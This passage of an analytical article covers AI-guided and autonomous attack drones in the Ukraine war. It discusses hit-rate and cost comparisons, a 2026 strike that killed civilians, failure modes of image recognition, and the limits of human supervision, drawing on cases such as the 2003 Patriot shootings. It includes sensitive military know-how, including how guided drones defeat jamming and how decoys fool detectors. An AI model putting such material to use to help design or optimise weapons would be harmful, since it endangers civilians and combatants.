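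The same article compares FPV drones with loitering munitions, factory-made weapons that can circle while their operator looks for a target. In its model of a war against a well-equipped enemy, disabling 450 armoured vehicles under unfavourable conditions takes about 3,200 FPV drones at €1,000 each or 1,020 loitering munitions at €35,000 each. The FPV drones cost €3.2 million in total and the loitering munitions €35.8 million. The inputs are estimates, but the price gap is too large for better reliability to close. A force might still prefer loitering munitions if it has few pilots or has to carry everything to a remote island.

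### Makers who found the technology disappointing

In June 2025, three months after the CSIS study, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), another Washington research group, published a less enthusiastic report, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. It found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. This doesn't contradict CSIS, since the drones can be accurate even if few are used. CSIS itself reported that Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it acquired that year.

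ISW's evidence on performance fits less well with a hit rate of 70–80%. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used along the front. It had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS, by contrast, gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat. ISW and CSIS may be describing different cameras and software, and ISW's source was only one of many manufacturers.

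The manufacturer also said that crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target for the guidance to start. The head of another drone company told reporters in 2024 that Russian jammers were along the front line rather than beside the targets, so pilots had trouble keeping contact with their drones from launch. Terminal guidance cannot help if the pilot never sees a target to mark, although cruise control might.

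Russia had earlier trouble with the Lancet-3, a loitering munition with an automatic lock. Video from January 2024 shows one locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. ISW notes that the available footage didn't show Lancets going after camouflaged targets. A tracker that relies on appearance will probably struggle when a target looks like its surroundings, and CSIS lists camouflage and decoys among the things that confuse both recognition software and people. It also claims that AI can spot some disguises that fool the human eye. Developers have to keep retraining their software as the disguises change.

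Darkness and bad weather limit both piloted and self-steering drones. CSIS warns that fog, rain, snow and night make ordinary cameras less effective. Jajcay points out that winter nights in Ukraine last 14 hours, and that few FPV drones had night vision because it doubled the price. Guidance software cannot track a target its camera doesn't show, so a better algorithm would not let a drone with a cheap camera track targets in these conditions.

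The drones' low price also limits their computing power. Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on inexpensive chips, and these models are quick to update. Bondar said in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* that developers often tailor the data to one sector of the front and one type of drone, because a high-flying reconnaissance drone films a vehicle from a different angle and distance than an FPV does. Software tailored this way may perform worse when the unit moves or changes its cameras.

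### What changed by 2026

Terminal guidance has spread widely since those assessments. In July 2026 the military journalist David Axe argued in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that it had largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay. According to Axe, FPV drones were the first to get it on a large scale, from 2025, followed in 2026 by longer-range fixed-wing drones, which began relentlessly attacking Russian supply convoys that spring.

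The number of guided drones is uncertain. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the 0.5% figure for 2024 was a minimum because it covered only drones that definitely had AI guidance. NORDA Dynamics alone had delivered more than 10,000 copies of its software to drone makers by November 2024. Bondar estimated that the military's goal was for at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have guidance. By September 2026, more than 200 companies in Ukraine were making AI drones, according to LB.ua's news report *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). That figure doesn't show what share of the drones at the front carry the software.

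The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial that addressed two of the complaints in ISW's assessment, about moving targets and range. The ministry and Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, invited seven companies to attack a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on from at least 500 metres and hit the vehicle while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed.

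With a hit probability p on each attempt, the chance of passing is

3p² − 2p³

A team with a 75% hit rate would pass 84% of the time, so the CSIS figures imply about six passes in seven. But the trial is too small to confirm those figures. If every team's true hit rate were only 60%, there would still be about a 23% chance of six or more teams passing. The ministry's description also doesn't mention jamming, darkness or camouflage. The trial shows that several companies can now do what one maker found difficult in 2025, at least on a test range.

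Ukraine's published total of drone hits cannot show whether drones that steer themselves hit more often, though more detailed combat data might. According to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026), Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, and units earn points for each hit, which they can spend on equipment. The total combines all kinds of drone and does not include the number of launches, so it cannot be used to calculate hit rates for drones with or without guidance. Requiring video may also undercount hits by guided drones that lose their link before striking, unless another drone films the impact.

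The ministry announced in September 2026 that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but it gave no starting number. The increase could come from launching ten times as many guided drones, with no change in accuracy. To measure the benefit, the ministry would need to publish both launches and hits for guided and piloted drones sent against similar targets.

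### A cable instead of software

Fibre-optic drones also avoid jamming, without additional perception or autonomy. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries commands and video as light. Radio noise cannot interfere with the signal, and a hill between the drone and the pilot doesn't block it. Russian forces began using these drones widely in mid-2024, while machine vision was still immature, according to ISW, and Ukraine then raced to catch up.

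The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can see the target until impact, choose the exact point to strike and break off the attack at the last moment. Jajcay adds that the drone saves power because it has no radio transmitter, so a crew can land it beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle. But the cable can snag on obstacles, and the drone cannot easily circle or double back without tangling it. Several operators he knew resisted using fibre-optic drones, which people considered even harder to fly than radio-controlled ones.

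Range was another early weakness. The first Ukrainian models reached 5 to 10 km, but in a later trial, described in The Odessa Journal's *Ukraine conducts first large-scale FPV drone test over fiber optics*, drones flew a course of more than 20 km with obstacles. Russian developers have also used fibre-optic drones as relays for other drones, which can extend their range to as much as 60 km, according to ISW. Radio links may be improving too. LB.ua's *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026) describes an April trial in which new FPV drones from eight makers flew up to 25 km and hit targets under several types of jamming, but it doesn't specify how they withstood the jamming.

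In 2025 a fibre-optic drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a comparable radio-controlled one. At $1,000 per attempt, it would have to hit 80% of the time to match the $1,250 per hit of a $500 piloted radio drone that hits 40% of the time. Where jamming has cut the radio drone's hit rate to 15%, the fibre-optic drone needs to hit only 30% of the time. A $600 guided drone that hits 75% of the time costs $800 per hit, which is less than the fibre-optic drone would cost even if it never missed. If the guided drone hits 50% of the time, it costs $1,200 per hit, and the fibre-optic drone would have to hit more than 83% of the time to cost less.

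These comparisons don't account for pilot skill. A cable preserves the link, but someone must still fly a difficult aircraft all the way into the target. Terminal guidance lets people with less training do the job, which is a large advantage for an army short of soldiers. But if the link fails after the pilot has locked on, no one can call off the attack.

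## What changes when the weapon chooses its own target?

With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses and marks the target, and the software only has to follow it. An *autonomous weapon*, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* notes that the US military and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, define such weapons in almost the same words.

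People have to describe in advance what an autonomous weapon should attack, because nobody points it at a particular target. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* calls this description a "target profile". It can be as simple as pressure on a plate or as complex as the appearance of a truck. The weapon attacks anything it detects that matches the profile, so the user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

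Choosing a target also requires better perception than following one, because the software has to distinguish targets from everything else in the area, including things its developers didn't anticipate.

### Mines and the Harpy

Naval contact mines and landmines select their own targets with hardly any perception. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. An anti-vehicle mine usually needs a load of more than 100 kg to trigger it, so a person on foot is unlikely to set it off, but a bus will do so as surely as an armoured personnel carrier. Because weight barely distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones, soldiers have to keep civilian vehicles away from the mines, for example by closing the road, fencing the field and keeping a map. These precautions stop working when the front moves or somebody loses the map.

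The Harpy, an Israeli drone developed in the 1980s, attacks radars. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles there for hours with a receiver tuned to radar signals. The software compares each signal with a stored list of radar types. If one matches, the drone dives at the transmitter and explodes.

The Harpy needs no camera and has no information about the scene below, but it selects targets far better than a mine does because it homes in on air-defence radars, which few civilians operate. How well a weapon selects targets depends on how closely the signal it detects matches the difference between military and civilian objects, and even a crude signal can match it closely.

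But the signal doesn't show what is next to the radar. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. With a Harpy, people have to make that judgement before launch, for every place in the search area where a radar might be. The enemy can also switch a radar off to hide it, or set up a cheap transmitter as a decoy.

### Selecting by appearance

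Trucks, guns and fuel tanks don't broadcast a distinctive signal, so a drone hunting them has to recognise them by sight. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says Russia has begun to do this with the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone with a range of 50 to 60 km. He says these drones usually run YOLOv5, an object detector that anyone can download.

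Developers train a detector on thousands of pictures in which someone has drawn a box around each object of interest and labelled it. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its boxes and labels come close to the ones people drew. In flight, the network outputs boxes for each camera frame, each with a label and a score. The program discards every box that scores below a threshold and can then steer the drone towards one of the remaining boxes.

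People set the threshold for flagging a target. With a low threshold, the software misses few targets but flags many other things. CSIRO's team in the underground competition could use very sensitive software because a person checked each detection. No one can check the detections of a drone that has no radio link.

A crew can send such a drone to attack a warehouse without knowing which one it will hit. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov explains that the crew can give the drone a direction, show it what a warehouse looks like and have it attack the first one it comes to.

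### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, based on findings by Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators.

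Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of that investigation, reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group was transmitting. Recovered drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that sells from $249. It was unencrypted, so the specialists could read its contents. It held pictures of the terrain, which the drone compared with its camera view to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

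People had therefore set the course, the destination and the types of target. The investigators believe the software was meant to pick the exact object to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks.

Part of this account is inference. The missing antennas show that nobody was steering, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone on a fixed, programmed route wouldn't need antennas either. The code is better evidence, since a drone that only dives at stored coordinates has no use for a list of object types. But the code shows what the drone could do, not what it did in its last seconds. The point of impact doesn't help, because the drone hit a wall on the way. A log of its detections from that flight would settle the question, but nobody has published one.

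It is also unclear how much of the evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators recovered modules from this attack as well as from intact drones. But according to Rzeczpospolita, the two drones that the reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its products, which supports only the claims about hardware. The other claims come from officials and specialists on one side of the war. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita's version of her statement includes the condition that the findings hold up.

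Reports also differ on how much the software chose. Meduza reports that operators picked the petrol station and the software picked a part of it, while Hindustan Times reports that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. Which description is right depends on how far from the station the drone could search. If it could search only the forecourt, it was choosing an aim point on a target that people had already selected. Without that limit, it could have chosen a similar object elsewhere, such as a propane tank behind a school.

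The drone flew too low and hit a building, which piloted drones also do, so the deaths are not evidence that its software misidentified anything. But this drone had no pilot, and a pilot with a working video link might have seen the wall in time, or the people beneath it.

Drones had probably selected their own targets before. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. It also reports that Ukraine recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. UNIAN's *Силы обороны впервые сбили российские дроны "Молния" с искусственным интеллектом* describes Ukrainian interceptors shooting down AI-equipped Molniyas near Zaporizhzhia in late June, when Russian crews were launching up to ten on an average day.

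Outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a drone chose its own target. According to Hindustan Times, a drone with terminal guidance can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that selects its own target, differing only in software and the operator's role. Ukraine's specialists were able to examine the software because its makers had left it unencrypted.

### How image recognition goes wrong

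A detector is most reliable on pictures that resemble its training data. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told reporters that developers had trained the Zaporizhzhia system in virtual reality. Computer-generated scenes are cheap to produce, and the computer can label them automatically, but they may lack the smoke, mud and low winter sun of a real front.

A network may also learn to rely on a feature its developers didn't intend, because it picks up whatever best separates the labels in its training data. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin demonstrated this in 2016 by deliberately training a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow behind it. Similarly, if most of the tanks in a training set stand on churned earth, a network could mistake a tractor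 in a ploughed field for a tank, and tests on pictures from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem.

In war, the enemy also tries to cause mistakes. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition. An inflatable decoy tank instead attracts an attack to something worthless. An error rate measured before the enemy adapts may therefore be wrong a month later. Disguise can also put civilians in danger. If soldiers travel in ordinary vans, their enemy may add vans to the target profile, and the software will then flag every van.

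Better cameras and more training data can reduce these errors, but they help much less when the appearance of a person or object doesn't reveal its legal status. A car carrying soldiers looks like a car carrying a family, and a propane tank that supplies an army looks like one that supplies a block of flats. A soldier who is surrendering still wears his uniform, but the laws of war now forbid attacking him. He may show his intention by raising his hands or waving a white cloth, though a wounded soldier may be unable to do either.

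People cannot always tell whether a soldier is fighting or surrendering, but they can wait, ask or draw on other information. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone overhead that he wanted to surrender. The pilots understood, dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him into captivity. If the drone had relied on a detector that labeled him only as "soldier", his gesture would not have stopped an attack. To do what the pilots did, a machine would have to interpret an improvised gesture and be able to do something other than attack.

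### When most alarms are false

Even accurate software can be wrong about most of the objects it flags if real targets are rare. Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. Its software detects 95% of the military vehicles and mistakenly flags 2% of the civilian ones. On average it flags 9.5 military vehicles (95% of 10) and 19.8 civilian ones (2% of 990). The military share of the flagged vehicles is

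9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) ≈ 32%

About two in three of the objects the drone might attack are civilian, even though its software correctly classifies about 98% of the vehicles it sees. The civilian share depends heavily on where people send the drone.

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Military share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20.0 | 5% |
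| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18.0 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10.0 | 98% |

When the same software identifies a target, it is nearly always right on a battlefield that most civilians have left but nearly always wrong in a city with few soldiers. A manufacturer's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't know the mix of military and civilian vehicles in the search area.

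In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%, or one civilian vehicle in 940, for nine in ten flagged vehicles to be military. Raising the threshold is one way to lower the rate. If a higher threshold cut false alarms to 0.1% and detection to 60%, the drone would flag six military vehicles and about one civilian one, so 86% of the flagged vehicles would be military. But it would also miss four of the ten military vehicles, which a commander short of drones might not accept.

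A longer search also makes a false alarm more likely. If errors are independent, the chance that the drone passes n civilian vehicles without flagging any is 0.98^n, which drops below half after 35 vehicles. Real errors are likely to cluster, like the rover's on sand, so the drone might raise many false alarms in one village and none in the next.

With terminal guidance, these false alarms matter much less because a person has already chosen one vehicle, though they may have chosen the wrong one. A person could also review the 29 flagged vehicles and reject the 20 civilian ones, if they had a communications link, enough time and the willingness to overrule the software.

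### Could such weapons spare civilians?

At the 2018 UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that better sensing and autonomous functions can reduce harm to civilians. One of its examples was a mine that destroys or deactivates itself after a set time. A simple timer makes the mine safer by adding an autonomous function, without improving its perception. The argument also covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but for those weapons it depends on four premises, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

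One assumption is that many civilians die because of mistakes, and some certainly do. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. Software that compared the building with a stored picture of the right one might have prevented the attack. But better recognition cannot save civilians when the attacker expects and accepts their deaths, or wants them dead.

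The argument also assumes that the machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. A robot doesn't tire or panic, and it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, since only a machine is at risk. The assumption is therefore plausible for telling a tank from a truck, but much less so for recognising a surrender. Automated systems have made grave errors even with simpler objects, as when Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified allied aircraft in 2003.

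A reduction in civilian deaths supports letting a weapon choose its own target only if the reduction depends on the weapon making that choice. Often it doesn't, because the same camera and detector could warn a pilot about civilians and leave the choice to the pilot. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't make that choice, and the autonomous drone should be compared with whatever the army would do instead. It may well kill fewer civilians than a barrage of unguided shells, but it is unlikely to do better than a fibre-optic drone with a careful pilot. If the alternative was not to attack, it can only add to the harm.

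Finally, armed forces have to use the extra accuracy to spare civilians, and attacks on petrol stations give reason to doubt that they will. Gwara Media reports that Russian forces used AI-guided V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, and local authorities in Zaporizhzhia list fuel pumps and propane tanks among the targets there. Under the laws of war, a petrol station is a civilian object unless its use contributes to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. If these stations were civilian objects, better recognition would only have made an unlawful attack more effective. In Zaporizhzhia, a drone that worked as intended would have hit propane tanks beside an apartment building and could have killed more people than the drone that failed.

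Accurate weapons can also lead to more attacks, because they make each one cheaper. If an attack harms half as many civilians on average but an army carries out three times as many attacks, the total number of civilians harmed rises by half.

The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, disputes the claim that the new weapons are more humane and precise. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Rotes Kreuz* (2026), she said that wars fought with the latest technology have led to indiscriminate destruction. Her argument is a reason to distrust the fourth premise, but it doesn't separate the effect of the technology from the aims of the armies that used it.

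The ICRC's more fundamental objection is that autonomous weapons are hard to predict. A commander is supposed to judge whether an attack is lawful before making it, and that is difficult without knowing what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Artillery is more predictable, even though no gunner knows exactly where a shell will land, because shells scatter in a measured pattern around a point that somebody chose, and most land close to that point. An autonomous weapon that errs may fly past its intended target and hit a different object kilometres away, depending on what is in view.

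The seriousness of the objection depends on the task. A Harpy flying over open desert for an hour is fairly predictable, unlike a camera drone loose over a suburb. This fits the ICRC's own position, which is to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people and to restrict the others strictly. The American argument is mostly about average harm, while the ICRC's is about foreseeing the effects of particular attacks. Both could be right, because a weapon might kill fewer civilians overall and still leave its users unable to say which civilians it would put at risk.

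### What evidence would decide it

Trials on a test range usually measure hits. The Ukrainian trial of guided drones, for example, tested whether each could strike one moving vehicle. A trial of target selection would also need many civilian vehicles for the drone to leave alone. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below the roughly 0.1% required in the earlier example, the software would have to examine about 2,800 civilian vehicles without flagging any. The vehicles would have to be varied and new to the developers, and some of the trials would need bad weather and people trying to fool the camera.

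The same trials could test the objection about predictability. Before each flight, the users would write down what they expected the drone to attack and what they were sure it would not. Accurate forecasts in unfamiliar places would greatly weaken the objection, while forecasts that were accurate only on the range where the developers had tuned the software would strengthen it somewhat.

It is harder to establish whether such weapons reduce harm in practice. That would require records of launches, hits and civilian casualties for autonomous drones, piloted drones and artillery in attacks on similar targets in similarly populated places. Such records are scarce for drones without antennas, which transmit no data and usually destroy whatever they have stored when they explode. Investigators would have to rely on unexploded drones, footage from other drones and evidence on the ground.

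None of this would test the premise about how armies use accuracy. To test it, investigators would need to see the target profiles that armies load into their drones and check whether attacks near civilians become more frequent as the drones improve.

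## Can a person still supervise a robot that acts mostly alone?

People supervising a robot miss some of its mistakes, and they can miss more as the robot gets better at working alone. This can happen even when the radio link is perfect and the robot would stop if told to. The earlier estimates of when to let a robot decide for itself assumed that a person checking its decisions would catch every mistake.

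### Why watching is harder than doing

Suppose a robot makes a wrong decision with probability e, and its supervisor catches a share c of the wrong ones. The chance that a decision is wrong and nobody catches it is

e(1 − c)

Making a robot more accurate may not reduce the number of errors that get past its supervisor. Suppose, using invented rates, that a robot errs once in 20 decisions and the supervisor catches 90% of the errors. Five mistakes then get through in every 1,000 decisions. If engineers improve the robot so that it errs only once in 100 decisions, the supervisor rarely sees a mistake and may pay less attention. If the supervisor then catches only half the errors, five in 1,000 still get through. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research that found a similar tendency. People made more errors of over-reliance with automation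 that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Supervisors also get less practice. If software does the steering, a person takes over only when the software fails, which tends to happen on the hardest ground. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. Perseverance's drivers had to take over in 2024 on the ground that Autonav couldn't handle, though planning about a quarter of the rover's driving themselves presumably helps them stay in practice.

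A supervisor also has worse *situation awareness*, the psychologists' term for knowing what is happening around the machine, what that means and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor may see only a dot moving along a map, not the rocks that a person steering the robot has to look at. According to Yang and colleagues, research has generally found that people know less about a machine's state as it becomes more automated.

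An operator who has a poor picture of the situation is slow to take over. If an attack drone is 11 seconds from its target and its operator needs eight to work out what the camera is showing, the operator has only three left to correct the drone's course. More time doesn't always help. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 during a routine cruise, so the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had more than four minutes, but they never recovered from the stall that followed, and all 228 people on board died.

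*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Errors of omission are probably the greater danger with a robot that works mostly alone, because its supervisor may look only when it sends an alert. Experiments, however, have mainly measured errors of commission.

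### How often people give way to a machine

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulated drone mission run with 135 people and then repeated online with 423. In each trial, participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

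The robot's opinions were random, and it had told participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, they still changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In the first, people's initial answers were right 72% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed, little better than chance. They changed their answers mostly when they were unsure. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed 68% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65% when a machine only displayed its opinion in a text box.

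The participants were not soldiers, and the task didn't resemble any real targeting procedure. They also had no way to check the robot, because the symbol had disappeared and nobody told them afterwards who had been right. It can be reasonable to defer to a partner who seems more competent, but they were wrong to assume the robot was competent without any evidence.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". They could check the advice against the aircraft's shape and change their answer. In the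 easier trials, all the features they needed were at least partly visible.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

These figures understate how persuasive the advice was, because wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, wrong advice led cadets to change roughly 10% of their right answers and civilians about a third. Both rates are well below those in the drone simulation, probably in part because people in this experiment could compare the picture with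 a guide.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI are a likely reason the cadets did better, but acknowledge they haven't proved it. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that people distrust machines far more often than they over-trust them. But the true rate of unwarranted distrust may be much lower. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

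Automation bias depends on working conditions as well as training. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, while many of the nine had used online workers with little at stake and a reason to hurry. This suggests that professional robot operators may be less prone to the bias if they aren't rushed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Robot operators would probably also reject fewer bad requests if their console needed one key press to approve a request and five to reject it.

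### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. Its computers classify each object and, as MIT Technology Review explains, display the results as icons on a screen. Its *identification friend or foe* (IFF) system also sends friendly aircraft a coded signal that calls for a coded reply.

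In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a US Army Patriot battery destroyed it after mistaking it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. Both men in the Tornado died. The Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

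The battery's crew had little means of checking the computer's conclusion. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, probably because it had lost power, though FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it appeared to be working normally to the men on board. Parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so it was operating in what the military calls "autonomous mode", which means apart from the wider air-defence network, not without a crew. Its newly trained operators were in the loop and fired at the Tornado themselves, but nobody outside the battery could tell them that the icon was wrong.

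Britain's junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the board of inquiry had found no single cause. The immediate cause was that the battery, following its rules for self-defence, had misidentified the aircraft. The ministry also named the Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, its firing doctrine and the crew's training as factors. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's IFF equipment and said the crew had followed existing procedures. Both accounts can be true, in which case it is slightly unfair to accuse the crew of automation bias, because their procedures permitted them to fire on the computer's classification and they had little evidence against it.

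On 2 April, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot responded by bombing a radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion, so about two of the 11 objects they destroyed were friendly aircraft. Real targets were rare, as in the earlier example of a drone searching among civilian vehicles, and this raises the share of false alarms.

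The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed all three incidents. According to SpaceNews, the Board concluded in its summary that the Patriots had been given too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also criticised the identification systems and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The Board called the problem "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

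Giving the Tornado battery's operators a greater role would have helped only if they had also had more time or another source of information. If they had seen the same icon, received no response from the aircraft and had the same minute to decide, they might well have fired anyway. People can also be wrong when they overrule a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

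### One supervisor and five drones

The Patriot crew had to judge one object in a minute. A person who supervises several robots may have to judge several. If each of k drones sends a request every T seconds, and each request takes s seconds to judge, the supervisor's load is

ks/T

The load is the share of the supervisor's time needed to handle requests. If five drones each send one request a minute and each judgement takes 15 seconds, the load is 5 × 15/60 = 1.25. That is 75 seconds of work every minute, more than one person can do.

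The supervisor can answer four requests a minute but receives five, so one in five gets no answer in time. If the supervisor is in the loop, each drone waits for approval and gets an answer every 75 seconds on average instead of every 60. With the supervisor on the loop, a fifth of the decisions go ahead without human review.

A load just below 1 is still too high, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they come at random and each takes the same time to judge, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is

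load × s / (2(1 − load))

With two drones, the load is 0.5 and the average wait is 7.5 seconds. A third drone raises the load to 0.75 and the average wait to 22.5 seconds. At a load of 1, the queue grows without limit. A supervisor who is always answering requests also has no time to look around, so their situation awareness declines.

The table shows four ways to bring the load down. The times for quicker glances and batch approval are assumptions.

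| Response | New arrangement | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer drones | Three drones instead of five | 0.75 |
| Quicker glances | 8 seconds per request instead of 15 | 0.67 |
| Batch approval | All five requests judged together in 40 seconds | 0.67 |
| Fewer requests | One request from each drone every two minutes | 0.63 |

Giving each supervisor fewer drones is the only one of these changes that lets them check as many decisions per drone as before, and as carefully. It is also the most expensive, because five drones then need two supervisors, and an army that bought autonomous drones to save on pilots will not want to pay for them.

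A supervisor who spends less time on each request still formally makes every decision but is less likely to catch mistakes. Suppose five drones send 300 requests an hour, 15 of which are wrong, and the supervisor catches 90% of the wrong ones when taking 15 seconds over each request but only 60% when taking eight. The number of wrong requests approved rises from 1.5 an hour to six. Both cases might satisfy a rule that requires human judgement before every strike, since a person has still approved each one.

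Batch approval lets an operator decide on five drone requests at once. This can work well when the requests are similar, such as five search areas on a map, and an unusual one may stand out. But to reject one request, the operator has to pick it out of the batch, and people correct fewer errors when correction takes effort. The first drone to ask may also have to wait most of a minute for the others.

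Cutting the number of requests gives the drones more autonomy, because they now make half of those decisions without an operator. This can be worthwhile for robots that seldom need help. In the underground searches, for example, steering took up little of the operators' time, although they also had to review what the robots found. A supervisor's workload therefore depends as much on how often the robots request help as on how many robots there are.

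In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of capacity as a condition of any control. Drawing on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, they argue that whoever is in control needs enough power to deal with whatever gets in the way, which includes being able to intervene often enough. A supervisor with a load of 1.25 can't intervene often enough, however good each judgement is.

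### Does autonomy subtract from control?

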